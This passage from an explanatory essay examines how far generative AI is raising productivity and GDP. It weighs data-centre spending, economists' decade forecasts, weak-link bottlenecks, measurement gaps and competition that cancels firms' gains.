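Surveys of time saved suggest a larger effect than the official figures do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that earlier research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1%. This is a rise in the level of productivity, and it would be hard to detect if spread over several years. Workers may also spend some of the saved time on things that don't raise output.

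None of this rules out tenfold gains in particular teams. With fixed proportions, if teams that did 0.1% of the economy's work all became ten times as productive, national output would rise by only about 0.09%. But the figures are strong evidence that such gains are not already common across office work.

### Building data centres and using them

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Its use adds to GDP separately, by helping people produce more. Reports that AI is driving American growth often refer only to the construction.

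In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centres and their equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which add to foreign output. The economy was also close to full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and discouraged other investment, such as housing.

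The boom in AI shares had a similar effect to the construction, because people tend to spend more when their shares rise in value. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6%. In Furman's model, if both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. He stresses that this is one model and not the definitive answer.

The 0.6% doesn't include any gains from AI making workers more productive. Furman thinks he sees early signs of such gains, but he calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out. His estimate therefore can't confirm or refute Levie's claim about teams.

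Furman had earlier calculated that without data centres and information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That calculation makes the effect look larger because it only removes one category of spending from the total. The 2026 estimate also allows for imports and for what the rest of the economy would have done instead. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that the investment boom contributed less to GDP growth than the amount spent would imply.

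The planned construction only makes financial sense if AI does far more than 2% of the economy's work or earns a great deal abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or about 29% of one year's GDP in total. If the only result were a permanent 1.8% rise in output, each dollar invested would produce about 6 cents of extra output a year, before subtracting the cost of electricity and replacement chips. Investors evidently expect more than that, though many investors in the railway and telecoms booms earned less than they expected.

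### Forecasts for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in 2024. He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15% on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.75% over the decade, consistent with Jones and Tonetti's summary of his estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

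Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year, questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimating 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure. The choice of inputs matters so much because the method multiplies them. If AI made Acemoglu's 5% of tasks ten times as productive, it would cut their cost by 90% instead of 15%. With fixed proportions, that would add nearly 0.5 points a year for ten years.

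Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments with chat assistants, so his forecast is of little use for judging agents that can do a day's work on their own. He also expected AI to struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context or have no clear measure of success. That objection has held up better, since office workers still have trouble giving agents the context they need.

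Later forecasts were mostly higher. In June 2025, economists at the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in heavily exposed countries such as the United States. That November, Anthropic put the gain from existing models at 1.8 points a year over the next decade. Its researchers had asked Claude, which the company sells, to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The conversations didn't include the time people later spent checking the work. In January 2026, Anthropic cut the estimate to about 1 point a year after allowing for failed tasks.

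An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would be a very large gain for a country, raising output per hour by about 10% after ten years. Most teams could still be gaining far less than tenfold.

### What could hold growth back

Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, expects both AI's enthusiasts and its critics to be disappointed. According to Brown, Andreessen argues that technology and media change quickly, so innovation there raises productivity and lowers prices, while health care, education and housing change slowly because regulation and limited competition protect old ways of working. He concludes that productivity "may not grow very much".

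The slow industries matter more over time because progress makes the fast ones cheaper. Suppose the fast industries make up 20% of the economy's costs and become ten times as productive, while the rest don't improve. If the economy keeps using both groups' output in the same proportions, the fast industries' share of costs falls to 2.4%. Another tenfold gain there would raise total output by only about 2%.

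But the first tenfold gain would raise total output by 22%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, roughly doubling it. So regulation of the slow industries could produce the stagnation Andreessen describes only if the fast industries gained much less than tenfold or made up a much smaller part of the economy.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise organisations more than regulators. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly its effects appear. Their view fits the evidence from electrification and from the startups that gained by studying how others had reorganised, as well as Levie's forecast that agents will take years to spread beyond engineering.

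It is uncertain how many years the gains would take to show up in the wider economy. An economist quoted by Fortune in July said that new technology usually takes 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that three to five years for AI would be "a huge change". In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Stephen Messer (2026) predicts a lag of five to eight years. He founded a company that sells AI, so he has reason to encourage customers to hurry. Still, the delay could plausibly be shorter than it was for electricity, since companies don't need new buildings to use AI.

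### If AI speeds up research

The small forecasts are based on AI doing existing work more cheaply. AI could have a larger effect if it also discovered new products and better ways to make them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI can speed up invention in this way. They add that overall growth can rise only if AI's contribution is larger than the fading gains from earlier computers and software.

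Research has weak links too. A model might identify a promising drug in a day, but the clinical trial could still take years. Ideas also become harder to find. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate. A one-time tenfold gain in research productivity would speed up discovery at first. But if research spending stayed the same, the growth rate would fall back to its starting level once the stock of ideas reached about 2.2 times its original size.

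For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more and more tasks. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more of production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process at two speeds. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace of the past 70 years across private business. Annual growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

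In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In a later version, from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Income in the model eventually becomes infinite unless some essential tasks always require people, a sign that its equations no longer describe a real economy. The simulation starts with growth of 4.7%, more than double the latest US productivity growth, so the economy is not yet on that path.

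The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) considers even this too slow and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that AI will automate work sooner than Jones assumes. At that rate, the economy would double every two years and eight months. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists see as serious constraints. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

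Brown reports that Jones is on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic. Jones doesn't deny that an explosion is possible, but he argues that nearly all the weak links have to disappear first. AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming makes fast automation of research more believable than it was in 2024. It is weaker evidence for fast automation of construction, nursing or clinical trials, where people still have to do much of the work in person.

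### What the statistics miss

Official figures could understate AI's benefits. Statisticians often estimate the output of services by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose a law firm used to earn $1 million from 1,000 contracts and now earns $1 million from 2,000. Measured output doubles if the index tracks the price per contract, which has halved, but stays the same if it tracks the firm's hourly fees, which haven't changed.

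US statisticians value software that a company writes for its own use mainly by what it cost to produce. If a team like those Levie describes wrote ten times as much useful software for the same pay, measured investment could stay almost unchanged. The gain would appear later, and in another part of the accounts, if the software helped the company sell more.

Improvements in quality are also hard to measure, such as clinicians making more eye contact when they use an AI scribe. Free services can reduce GDP. If someone gets a good answer from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200, GDP falls by $200 even though the person is better off.

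*What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large benefits to households from online shopping and fast internet access. But economists have used such unmeasured benefits to explain disappointing productivity before. In 2017, Chad Syverson calculated that even generous estimates of the value of digital technology accounted for only part of the output the United States had lost to slow growth since 2004. Statistics also missed many benefits before AI, so mismeasurement can hide a recent acceleration in productivity only if the statistics now miss more than they used to.

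Large gains in some teams may also take time to show up in the wider economy. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up about a decade later. The productivity J-curve could produce a similar delay for AI, but Solow's example only makes it reasonable to wait.

### When one company's gain is another's loss

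A company's gain can be real and still add little to national output. Suppose two insurers compete for 1,000 customers, and one uses AI agents to run ten times as many advertisements. It wins 200 customers from the other, and its revenue per employee rises. The other insurer then does the same and wins them back. Both now run ten times as many advertisements and pay for more AI, but together they still insure the same 1,000 customers.

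Neither insurer can stop without losing customers to the other. Opposing lawyers can get into the same position if each uses AI to write longer arguments that the other has to answer. This problem is especially likely with marketing output, which was Levie's own example of a tenfold gain outside engineering.

Competition doesn't always cancel the gain. If an insurer uses AI agents to settle claims at lower cost and cuts its prices, customers benefit even when all its rivals do the same. Advertisements can also help people find a product that suits them better. The national benefit depends on whether AI makes the product better or cheaper, or only helps one seller take business from another.

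Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that the gains executives reported came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. New products can benefit everyone, but some of a firm's higher demand may come from its competitors. In the same survey, measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

According to Brown, Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, told the Federal Reserve conference in November that the number of new businesses starting on its platform each week had doubled in a year. Nothing like it had happened in Stripe's 15-year history. AI is a plausible cause, because founders can now build products and websites without hiring programmers, and startups are more willing than established companies to let agents work alone.

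The figure counts new businesses, not their output. Some may never make a sale, and others may be second or third attempts by the same founder. Stripe may also have won customers who would otherwise have used a rival payment service, so business formation across the economy may have risen less. As with the new apps in Apple's App Store, more launches do not necessarily lead to more use.

Even if the new businesses are as good as earlier ones, their immediate effect on output would be small. If one year's new businesses normally produce 1% of national output, doubling their number would add at most 1%, and less if they take sales from existing firms. They could matter much more after several years if a few grow large or force older companies to improve. Stripe could test this by publishing how many of them still take payments a year later, and how much they earn compared with businesses that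 started before AI agents spread.
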